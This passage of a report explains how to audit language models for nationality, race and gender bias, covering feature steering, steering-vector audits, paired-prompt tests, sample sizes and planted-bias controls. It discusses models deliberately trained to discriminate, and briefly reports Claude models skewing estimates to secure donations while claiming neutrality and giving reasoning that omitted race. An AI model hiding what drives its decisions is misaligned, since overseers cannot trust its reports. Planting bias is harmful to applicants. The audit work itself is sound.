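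The researchers then used a benchmark called AxBench. In it, a judge model scores steered answers from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. An earlier study had found that features performed poorly on this benchmark. The table shows results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
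| Features, earlier study | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, repeated by Arad and colleagues without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true compared with the earlier study. Compared with their own repetition of that study, selecting features multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the gain appeared before they selected any features, perhaps because they used different instructions. The last row also averages only the features that passed the test. If a nationality has only one feature and it fails, the tester still has no good way to steer the model on that nationality.

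Better labels may matter as much as output scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts. A feature that was active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere got the label "baseball". With these labels, and a strength chosen separately for each feature, steering came close to low-rank fine-tuning on AxBench. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. This surprised the researchers, because a feature can be active whenever baseball comes up without making the model write about it. They kept only the best matches and common tags, so their result may be weak evidence about rare groups.

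Two other papers from 2026 support parts of both positions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found that picking the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour was not the best way to steer it. A large autoencoder often splits one concept among several features, and including these related features could improve the choice. *Look Before You Steer* first discarded features that barely changed the output, but between 2.7% and 46% of the remaining features, depending on the model and layer, still did not respond sufficiently at any strength tested. Choosing features by their effect therefore helps but does not guarantee control.

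Someone who wants to bias a model would find prompting much easier than feature steering, and prompting still performs better on these benchmarks. But the benchmarks measure how well a model brings up a topic such as Peru, not whether it rejects more Peruvians. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage" and see its value mainly in research.

### Using an internal signal as a test

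A tester can use steering to measure how strongly a model's decisions depend on race or gender. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* describes an audit that does this with one vector for each concept, computed from contrasting texts. Because the audit doesn't use autoencoder features, it needs no labels written by another model.

The researchers first remove or neutralise any explicit mention of the group in the test case. They then steer the activations h:

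h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v is the gender or race vector, v̂ is v scaled to length one, and ρ is how far the case already leans in that direction compared with neutral texts. Subtracting ρv̂ moves every case to the same neutral point. The setting λ, which runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, then moves the case towards one group or the other. The researchers scale v so that this range matches the strength of the signal in a separate set of texts.

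The audit's result is the slope S of a straight line through the outcomes:

outcome ≈ a + Sλ

If a model convicts 40% of defendants at λ = −1 and 60% at λ = 1, the slope is 10 percentage points per unit of λ, half the 20-point difference between the two ends. A model passes if S is below a limit the auditor sets in advance.

The researchers tried this on four invented uses of language models. In one, the model decided whether to convict a defendant, or whether to impose the death penalty, when the only evidence was a sentence in African American English or White Mainstream English. In the others, it rated the credit risk of 1,000 applicants, decided university admissions, and answered medical exam questions about patients. For comparison, the researchers also ran ordinary prompt swaps, changing the dialect, name, gender or ethnicity in the text.

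Both methods found little bias in most models for admissions and medicine, which is evidence that the steering audit does not always find bias. Their results differed most for convictions. Positive numbers in the table mean more convictions for Black defendants. The swap results are differences between groups in percentage points, and the vector results are slopes.

| Model | Swapping dialect | Swapping stated race | Vector from dialect texts | Vector from texts about racial identity |
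|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B (a legal model) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The researchers emphasise that both vectors show the same direction of bias in every model, while the two kinds of swap sometimes give conflicting results. They conclude that steering is the more robust test and detects dependence on race that swaps miss. The size of the bias is less certain, because Saul-7B's slope fell from about 20 to under 5 with the second vector, which came from a different layer and had a different scale.

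When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than white ones. Another possible interpretation of this column is that the models react differently to an explicit racial label than to an implicit signal, perhaps because developers trained them to be careful when race comes up. In that case neither test is wrong, since the steering audit measures the effect of an internal signal without the label, and the swap measures how the models treat a defendant whose file states a race. If a court's files do state race, the swap better describes how defendants are treated.

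The credit task gives the audit stronger support. Swapping "male" and "female" changed Llama-3.1's average predicted probability of bad credit by only 0.69 points, whereas the steering audit gave a slope of 5.11, with men more likely to get the bad rating. The researchers then replaced the stated gender with first names in ordinary prompts. The difference was about half a point when they used all names that leaned towards one sex, but 4.26 points when they kept only names given almost exclusively to girls or to boys. The audit had pointed to a bias that ordinary prompts could produce, and testing with strongly gendered names would have revealed it without access to the activations.

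The researchers also checked whether steering disturbed the model's use of other information, such as credit history. For each item *x*ᵢ in an application, they calculated the share of the variation in outcomes that it explained on its own:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

Steering on gender changed the shares of the main items by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. This is good evidence that the vector did not disrupt how the model used the applications. However, the vector could still have made every applicant look, say, two points riskier for a reason unrelated to gender, because all the outcomes would then move together and the shares would not change. Steering with random vectors of equal length would help detect this, but neither this study nor the mortgage study included that control.

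### What a label establishes about treatment

A label such as "Peruvian nationality" summarises the texts on which a feature was most active. It is evidence that the model has a direction associated with those texts, and a reason to try that feature early. The Morocco feature shows that this association still needs to be tested on words that resemble the group's name and on sentences that refer to the group without naming it. The label does not show whether turning the feature up will help the group, harm it or do nothing.

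Nor does an effect on output amount to disparate treatment. Let A(*g*, *c*) be the approval rate for group *g* when a feature is clamped at *c*, measured on files that are identical except for the group. What matters is the gap

G(c) = A(Danish, c) − A(Peruvian, c)

and how it compares with the gap in the unaltered model. A feature labelled "distrust of foreigners" that lowers approvals equally for both nationalities leaves G unchanged, however alarming the label. Clamping a nationality feature at one value for everybody may even narrow an existing gap, because that feature no longer differs between the applicants.

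Turning up a feature whose label names no group can also widen the gap between groups. If someone had trained a model to weigh debt more heavily for Peruvians, turning up a debt feature could lower Peruvians' approval rate more than Danes'. A tester who examined only features labelled with nationalities would not test the debt feature.

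## How does a paired-prompt test work, and how many pairs does it need?

A tester can measure how a model treats Danes and Peruvians without knowing anything about the model's features. The tester gives the model the same loan file twice, changing only the nationality, and repeats this with many files. Two inputs that differ only in the group they signal are *paired prompts*. If the model's decisions on them differ, they form a *discordant pair*.

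### From job applications to language models

The design comes from field experiments on employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. Most advertisements received four résumés. The researchers randomly gave two of them distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other two distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the white-named applicants and 6.45% of the Black-named ones. Of the employers who treated the two groups differently, 111 favoured the white names and 46 the Black names.

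The researchers picked first names that were far more common in one group's birth records than in the other's, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not perceive those names as Black, although they are distinctively Black in the records.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) repeated the experiment with more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Men and women received replies equally often on average because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Averaging results across several models or kinds of loan can hide a bias in the same way.

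An employer would notice two identical résumés, so both experiments used different ones and relied on chance to even out the differences. A language model normally answers each request with no record of earlier ones, so the tester can submit the same file under two nationalities. Any difference between the two answers must then come from the nationality or from randomness in the model's output.

### Building the pairs

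The test should use the decision that the model makes in practice, with the same system prompt and permitted answers. The cases must also allow the model's answers to differ between groups. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked models to rate patients' pain and choose a painkiller. In a trial run, each case included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time. A copied number cannot vary with race, so the researchers removed the patient's rating from the cases. In their larger study, nine of 17 model configurations offered an opioid to at least 95% of the white men used for comparison, so those configurations could hardly offer opioids more often to any other group.

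A loan test therefore needs plenty of borderline files. It also needs some weak ones, because a model can favour a group by approving people it should reject. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) includes unqualified candidates in its hiring tests for this reason.

Holding everything else fixed is difficult. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. But the male versions also contained phrases such as "technical lead" where the female ones had phrases such as "people manager", because real résumés often differ in this way. Five models estimated salaries about 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

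Some of that gap came from the phrases. On 300 résumés, the researchers gave both versions the same wording and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three of four models still gave the male version a higher estimate when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when acting as a senior expert. Where changing these details had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. A test for disparate treatment has to leave such phrases out or give them to both groups.

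Order can also affect the results. If two applicants appear in one prompt, the tester should swap their positions in half the cases, since a model may favour whoever comes first. If they appear in separate prompts, the tester should run the two groups' prompts in mixed order. Companies can change a hosted model without notice, so if the tester ran all the Danish files on Monday and all the Peruvian ones on Tuesday, an update in between could look like bias.

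Running the same prompt repeatedly shows how often a model's decision changes by chance, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. When Young and Matthews reran identical prompts, Google's Gemma 3 changed its decision on strong opioids in 17.9% of comparisons. When they also changed the patient's stated race or sex, the figure was 19.3%. Nearly all of those changes would have happened anyway, so a report that "changing the patient's identity changed one decision in five" would be true but badly misleading. Testers can turn off the random word choice, but hosted models sometimes vary even then.

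### Stating a nationality or implying it with a name

A loan file may state the applicant's nationality, while a job application usually gives only a name. Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured but Not Erased*, compared the two signals using BBQ's nationality questions. They replaced each nationality with a first name common in that country, so that an "Indian family" became "Santhosh's family", and used ten names for each of 68 nationalities. The table covers the questions whose right answer is "unknown". A bias score of 0 means no lean towards the stereotype, and 1 is the maximum.

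| Model | Bias score, nationality stated | Bias score, name only | Error rate with names, as a share of the rate with nationalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.035 | 0.006 | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.102 | 0.014 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.107 | 0.035 | 65% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.290 | 0.091 | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.046 | 0.012 | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.027 | 92% |

When given only names, the models still made most of their mistakes, but the mistakes followed the stereotypes much less. The models may treat people more fairly when given only a name, or they may often have been unable to infer nationality from it, in which case the lower scores are weak evidence of fairness. People of different nationalities share names. Pelosio and colleagues point out that Mohammed is now one of the most commonly registered names in the UK, and someone called José could be Peruvian, Mexican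 or Spanish. A test that used only names might therefore miss a model trained to reject only Peruvians.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because an explicit label may prompt caution where a name would not. A tester should therefore use both signals and check what the model infers from the names. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in 504 of their profiles. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic profiles almost every time, but only 48% of the Native American profiles and 8% of the white ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. The profiles also listed memberships and sometimes languages, so names alone would probably be weaker signals.

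A test needs more than one name for each group, because a model may react to the particular name. In the pain study, when names were the only signal, Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. The study used two names for white men, and the average difference was 0.133 points in comparisons with Greg Baker but only 0.010 points in comparisons with Todd Walsh.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of signalling a user's race: a name, an explicit label, a dialect or an earlier conversation. Using 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice, the researchers measured how far each signal shifted the answers from those given with no signal. The kind of signal seemed to matter more than the race. The shifts for Black and white users had a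 correlation of about 0.98 when the kind of signal was the same, compared with about 0.66 for users of the same race when the kind of signal differed.

Different signals sometimes indicated bias in opposite directions. Part of the reason is that an earlier conversation brings in other topics, and a dialect changes the wording of the question. A tester who finds no bias with names therefore should not assume that the model would also show no bias when a nationality is stated.

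### Counting the discordant pairs

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs of loan files. In 60 pairs the model approves only the Danish applicant, in 20 it approves only the Peruvian, and in the other 920 it makes the same decision for both. The gap in approval rates is (60 − 20)/1,000, or 4 percentage points.

McNemar's test, which Tripathy and Buckmann used on their mortgage applications, asks whether such a gap could easily arise by chance. It ignores the 920 pairs that agree. If nationality made no difference, each discordant pair would be as likely to favour one applicant as the other, like the toss of a coin, and the 80 pairs should split roughly 40 to 40. With *b* pairs in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is

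χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here it is 40²/80 = 20. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 20 or more about eight times in a million. As a small correction, some researchers subtract 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring it, which gives 19.0. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2.3 to 5.7 points.

The result is this clear because the files are paired. If the tester had used 1,000 files for the Danes and 1,000 different files for the Peruvians, and the model had approved 50% and 46%, the gap would again be 4 points. But it would not be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07), because chance differences between the two sets of files could explain it.

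The test also works when a model's decisions vary at random. This variation adds about equally to *b* and *c*, so it makes a real gap harder to detect but doesn't create a false one on average. Which group the discordant pairs favor is therefore better evidence of group bias than how many there are.

### How many pairs are enough?

The answer depends on the gap *d* that the tester wants to be able to detect and on the share *q* of pairs that will be discordant. A standard formula for the number of pairs is

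n = (z₁√q + z₂√(q − d²))² / d²

For the usual 5% significance threshold, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, z₂ is 0.84. Suppose 5% of pairs are discordant, with 4% favouring the Dane and 1% the Peruvian. The gap is then 3 percentage points, and 434 pairs are enough.

The number of pairs needed depends heavily on both quantities. Detecting a 1-point gap with the same share of discordant pairs takes about 3,900 pairs. Detecting a 3-point gap when 15% of pairs are discordant takes about 1,300. Testers rarely know *q* beforehand, so they should run a small pilot to estimate it.

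A tester who does not know which group to suspect has to make many comparisons. If the tester compares 100 nationalities with the Danes at the 5% threshold, about five will look significant even if the model treats everybody alike. The *Bonferroni correction* reduces these false positives by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, here to 0.05%. The stricter threshold raises z₁ to 3.48 and the number of pairs needed to about 1,035 per nationality.

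Comparing all 101 nationalities, including the Danes, with one another would require 5,050 comparisons and an even stricter threshold, but each comparison would need only about 1,530 pairs. The tester can reuse the same 1,530 files for every comparison, so the test would need about 154,500 answers, compared with about 104,500 when comparing each nationality only with the Danes.

Collecting this many answers need not cost much. Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for about 37,000 short responses from commercial services. Good test cases are harder to find than answers. Running one file a hundred times with each nationality produces a hundred pairs, but they mostly measure how the model treats that file.

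The first of Young and Matthews's two studies had only six cases. They used a *sign-flip test*, which reverses the direction of the difference in some of the cases and checks how often the average is as large as the real one. Six cases allow only 64 patterns of reversal, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/64, or 0.031, however often the models run. That is too high to be significant after correcting for the seven comparisons in each set. The researchers therefore relied mainly on a second study with 50 cases. Ideally, the 434 pairs in the loan test would come from 434 different files.

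Bonferroni's correction guards against even one false alarm, which can be too strict for a first search. A tester can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the reported results. Kline and colleagues held this rate to 5% and identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, so they would expect about one of the 23 to be a mistake. A tester could use this method to list suspected nationalities, then repeat the test on new files with Bonferroni's correction before accusing anyone.

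### When the test finds no difference

A small test will often miss a real bias. Suppose a lender runs 500 pairs, of which 15 favour the Dane and 10 favour the Peruvian. The gap is 1 percentage point and the test statistic is 25/25 = 1, which is far from significant. But the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +3 points, so the model could be rejecting an extra 3 Peruvians in every 100. The lender can say that it did not detect a bias, but it can't conclude that the model treats the groups equally.

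To support a claim of equality, the lender needs an *equivalence test*. The lender chooses a margin in advance, which is the largest gap it would regard as unimportant. It can claim equality only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction, which means the 90% interval for the gap must lie entirely inside the margin. In this example the interval runs from about −0.6 to +2.6 points, so the model passes with a margin of 3 points but not with a margin of 2. With the 2-point margin, the lender has shown neither a difference nor equality and needs more data. If 5% of pairs are discordant and there is truly no gap, about 1,070 pairs give an 80% chance of showing equality to within 2 points.

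In Young and Matthews's first study, no difference in pain ratings or opioid decisions remained statistically significant after correction. The pain ratings were equivalent to within one point on a scale of 0 to 10, but the data could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. Someone who read only the significance tests would have drawn the same conclusion about both outcomes.

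Choosing the margin takes judgement, and a company under suspicion has a reason to choose a wide one. Young and Matthews therefore also report the smallest margin that would cover all their results. In the 50-case study, it was about a quarter of a point for pain ratings but 16 percentage points for the decision to offer an opioid. The study therefore does not rule out a 5-point difference in opioid treatment, which some readers may consider serious.

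### Scores and written answers

Some decisions are numbers, such as an interest rate or a salary. The tester then averages the differences within pairs. To detect an average difference *d* with 80% power, the number of pairs must be about

n = (2.80 × s / d)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. This is a rearrangement of the formula that Young and Matthews use for the smallest difference their data could detect. If *s* is 1 point on a ten-point scale, finding a difference of 0.1 points takes 784 pairs.

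The same model can favour different groups in different outputs. In the résumé study, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries that were $899 higher on average for the male versions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked the same model whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, and it favoured women by 1.85 percentage points. The studies used different résumés, and the stereotyped phrases contributed to the salary gap, so the two results do not strictly conflict. Still, testing only a model's loan approvals gives a lender no evidence about whether the model is biased when it sets interest rates.

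Letters and explanations are harder to score. Testers usually have a judge model rate qualities such as politeness or helpfulness, but the judge may have its own group bias. If it rates the same rejection letter as colder when the letter is addressed to a Peruvian, the test will show a bias that the tested model does not have. The opposite tendency could hide a real bias.

The tester can find out by running a paired test on the judge, which means swapping only the names and nationalities in finished letters and checking that the ratings stay the same. The judge must also be able to detect real differences. To check that, the tester can plant a bias of known size, for example by deleting the explanation from a tenth of the letters to Peruvians, and see whether the ratings reflect it.

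Yashwant and colleagues recommend scoring the documents with a model from a different family than the model that wrote them, because a model may prefer its own style. This is sensible, but the paired test is still needed, because models from different companies learn from similar text and may share prejudices.

### What audits find without any planted bias

A test for induced bias must distinguish it from any bias the model already has. Gao and colleagues' audit, reported in June 2026, provides the best evidence of existing racial bias in hiring decisions. Each of 14 models judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real US job postings, and the applicants in a pair differed only in their names. The table shows six of the models. Positive gaps favour white-sounding names.

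| Model | Released | Gap (points) | Only the white-named applicant invited | Only the Black-named applicant invited | Discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
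| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% |

The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. None of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, and for seven of them the gap remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. The other four showed no significant gap. The pattern for gender was similar, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men and most of the newer models favouring women.

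Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that later training to make models fairer caused it. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only one of the 14 models from before 2024, so the comparison has just one example of the earlier generation. The result also may not extend beyond hiring, because Bowen and colleagues' loan study found a bias against Black applicants.

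Most of the gaps are small, but with 24,024 pairs even small gaps are statistically significant. The 95% interval for Gemma-4-31B's gap runs from −0.87 to −0.47. This excludes zero, so the model does favor Black names, but the whole interval is within one point of zero, so the gap also counts as equivalent to zero under a one-point margin.

In the second study of their medical audit, Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, and none remained statistically significant when they controlled the false discovery rate across all of them. Six remained significant when they corrected only within a single model configuration. All six showed higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients, and all came from prompts that stated the patient's race.

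*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) is the largest source on nationality, with 1.9 billion data points from 16 open-weight models in English, Russian and Chinese. The researchers wrote sentences that contain enough evidence for the right answer, then swapped the country, politician or company named in them. For example, if a sentence reports that a government's funding claims collapsed when its partners asked for proof, the model should rate that government as not credible, whichever country is named.

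The models' answers nevertheless depended on the country. Sweden scored +0.62 and Denmark +0.60, while Venezuela scored −0.53, Syria −0.91 and North Korea −1.26. Western industrialised countries averaged +0.28 and the Global South −0.05. These preferences ran in much the same direction in all three languages, though they were strongest in English. They did vary with the task; Israel, for example, scored above average on three tasks but −0.43 on one about breaches of international law.

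These scores are easy to misread, because they are relative. For each sentence, the researchers calculated

δ = (s − μ) / σ

where *s* is the model's rating with one country in the sentence, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its ratings over all countries. Denmark's +0.60 means that its ratings were, on average, 0.6 standard deviations above those of other countries. If σ is tiny, the difference in the ratings is tiny too, and 1.9 billion data points do not change that. The scores show which countries the models favour, but not how many loans a Peruvian would lose. The sentences also concern governments and states, and a model that distrusts a government may still treat its citizens fairly.

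Still, the ranking suggests that a lender's unaltered model might already lean slightly towards the Dane. A tester looking for an induced bias should therefore compare the altered model's gap with the original's rather than with zero. For example, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3 points, so training that shifted it 3 points against Black applicants would cancel this out, and the altered model would pass an ordinary paired test. To make the comparison, the tester can run the same pairs through both models and subtract the original's difference from the altered model's for each pair. Young and Matthews used this calculation to compare the same model with its reasoning switched on and off.

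The number of pairs needed also depends on how often the original model gives discordant decisions. Suppose somebody alters a model so that it rejects an extra 3% of applicants from one group, which adds about 3 points to the share of discordant pairs. By the formula above, detecting a 3-point gap would take about 460 pairs in Gemma-4-31B, which rarely gives discordant decisions, but about 1,280 in GPT-oss-120b.

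A tester who doesn't have the original model has to compare the model being tested with similar ones. A 3-point gap in favour of white names would look suspicious in a hiring model released in 2026, because none of the recent models in Gao and colleagues' audit has such a gap. But a 3-point gap in favour of Black names would not look suspicious, because Llama-3.1-8B has one and nobody is known to have planted it.

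## When does a paired test give the wrong answer?

A lender can run enough pairs, analyse them correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about its model. The model's answers may depend on how the tester asked, what the prompt left out, what else changed along with the group, or whether the prompt looked like a test.

### Rating one applicant or ranking several

Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education costs, using names to signal each claimant's race and gender. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher than white claimants. When the models ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than white claimants. Both gaps are tiny, but an auditor who used only one format could report the opposite bias from one who used the other.

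Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 12 files in each domain and presented each file under 40 different names, five for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked files in sets of four.

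Some sets contained the same file under four names, and others contained four files of different quality. Across the mixed-quality sets, each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position in the list. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of race, even though none of these sets looked like a test of it on its own.

The researchers did not find the reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, Black-named applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white-named ones, about half the advantage that Lukk found for Black claimants. White-named applicants were shortlisted 0.2 percentage points more often, a gap that could easily have been chance.

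The evidence against a reversal is weaker than these results suggest. The gap between Black and white applicants in ratings differed from the gap in rankings by only 0.01 standard deviations, but the 95% interval, −0.15 to +0.17, includes an effect of the size Lukk reported. The researchers then collected more hiring rankings and ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions for Black names. But Lukk had found the ranking penalty for Asian claimants and none for Black claimants. The models could also give tied ranks, so the result may not apply to audits that force a strict order.

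The largest effect Vohra and Ravikiran measured came from the order in which applicants were listed. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest group effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. They conclude that audit results reflect the design of the audit more than demographic bias, but the difference between those two effects was not statistically reliable. The group effects were also so close to zero that almost any other effect would be comparable in size. Swapping the applicants' positions keeps a preference for the first one from looking like group bias.

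The researchers found a more serious error in one of their own checks. When they reworded the instructions for a smaller batch of job applications, Black-named applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white-named ones. But their software had put the Black names on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those given white names. When they distributed the names evenly, the gap fell to about 0.01. A tester who drops some pairs or analyses only part of the data should therefore check that both groups still have the same applications.

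The result of a paired test can depend more on the task than on the wording. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova and Eremenko (2025) found negligible differences when models assigned different personas took a knowledge test. The differences were clearer when the models graded a user's answers, and pronounced when the models gave salary negotiation advice.

### Planting a bias to check the test

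If a test finds no bias, either the model has none or the test cannot detect it. A *positive control* helps to tell which. The tester plants a bias of known size and checks whether the test finds it.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in their triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Disparity the test found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
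| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rise with the size of the planted disparity, so the test responds to bias. But it could not distinguish the two smaller disparities from zero. Finding no disparity in the triage rankings is therefore evidence against one of 0.25 or more, but little evidence against one as small as Lukk's. The researchers acknowledge this and rely more on equivalence tests.

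A lender can do the same with its own results. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the model approves only the Dane in 21 and only the Peruvian in 19. The gap is 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to +1.4. In a copy of the results, the lender randomly picks ten pairs in which the model approved both applicants and changes the Peruvian's approval to a rejection. The gap is now 1.2 points, with an interval from −0.2 to +2.6, which includes zero, so the test would miss a bias of this size. If the lender changes 30 pairs instead, the gap is 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.8. The original result is therefore good evidence against a 3-point bias, but not against a 1-point bias.

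The control can also reveal faults in the test. If changing 30 rejection letters raised the measured gap by only one point, the software that reads the letters might be mistaking some rejections for approvals.

Changing the model's answers after it has given them checks only the later stages of a test, so this control would succeed even if the model had never noticed the applicants' nationality. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how well their models inferred race from the names, so names that signaled race only weakly could explain part of their result. A more demanding control would run the whole test on a model with a known bias, such as the copy of Gemma that Tripathy and Buckmann trained to reject applicants with Black-sounding names.

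The planted bias should also be about as large as the bias the tester is looking for. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked their software with a stand-in program that lowered scores for Black women's names by 25 points out of 100. The software detected the penalty, but the largest gap between group averages that they later reported in a real model was about 4.5 points. They used a separate simulation to estimate the smallest effect their test could detect. The kind of bias also matters, because a control that plants extra rejections does not show whether the test would detect colder letters or a bias that appears only with a trigger.

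A test also needs a *negative control*, a comparison with no bias to find. Vohra and Ravikiran used sets of four names, all from the same group. If a test regularly shows a gap between such names, its other results are suspect.

### When chance looks like a group difference

An early version of AgentFairBench shows how a test can find bias where there is none. Morla and colleagues tested each file with six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. The difference between the highest and lowest of the six scores was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same prompt, which they took as evidence of substantial bias.

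But the range of six numbers is usually larger than the range of two, even if all of them vary only by chance. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations for six numbers and 1.13 for two. The ratio is 2.25, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing a range of six numbers with a range of two. With ten groups, the ratio would be 2.73.

The researchers corrected this by comparing the six scores with the spread that six repeated runs would produce. They also shuffled the group labels within each file many times to see how often chance alone produced differences between group averages as large as the real ones. A tester who compares many nationalities at once should do the same.

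### What a bare prompt leaves out

A model may make different decisions in use than it does when the prompt contains only an application and a question. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés under different names and told them not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some tests told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

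These details produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, as in most of the recent models that Gao and colleagues audited. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's company description were the cause, but the gaps were about as large after they removed those phrases.

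It is hard to predict which details will matter. With Meta's description and a plain yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gaps, but they returned with the instruction to be selective, in a test that used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such details may matter partly because they change how many candidates are close to the cut-off, where a name can change the decision. Vohra and Ravikiran found no bias with minimal prompts, and that result may not hold for an employer's full instructions.

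The models' explanations did not reveal the gaps. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a bias unrelated to groups of people. When a donation to a good cause depended on an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, Claude models often adjusted the estimate to secure the donation while claiming to give an unbiased answer.

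Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the gaps by editing the models' activations. For race and for gender, they found the direction *u* that separates the two groups' average activations, using a separate set of invented decisions. They then edited each activation vector *v*:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the activations' component in that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages for Black and white candidates were 5 and 1, the edit would set every candidate's value to 3. Unlike ordinary steering, this gives every case the same value in the chosen direction.

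Applying this edit at every layer kept the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also reduced the gaps when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group, although a college also signals prestige. This suggests that a direction linked to race contributed to the gaps. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points in two models, 1.1 in Gemma-3-27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3-12B. The method requires access to activations, so the researchers could use it only on open-weight models.

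Ahsan and Wallace had less success with realistic medical tasks when they switched off a single autoencoder feature. This may be because editing a whole direction at every layer leaves the model fewer other ways to use the same information, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

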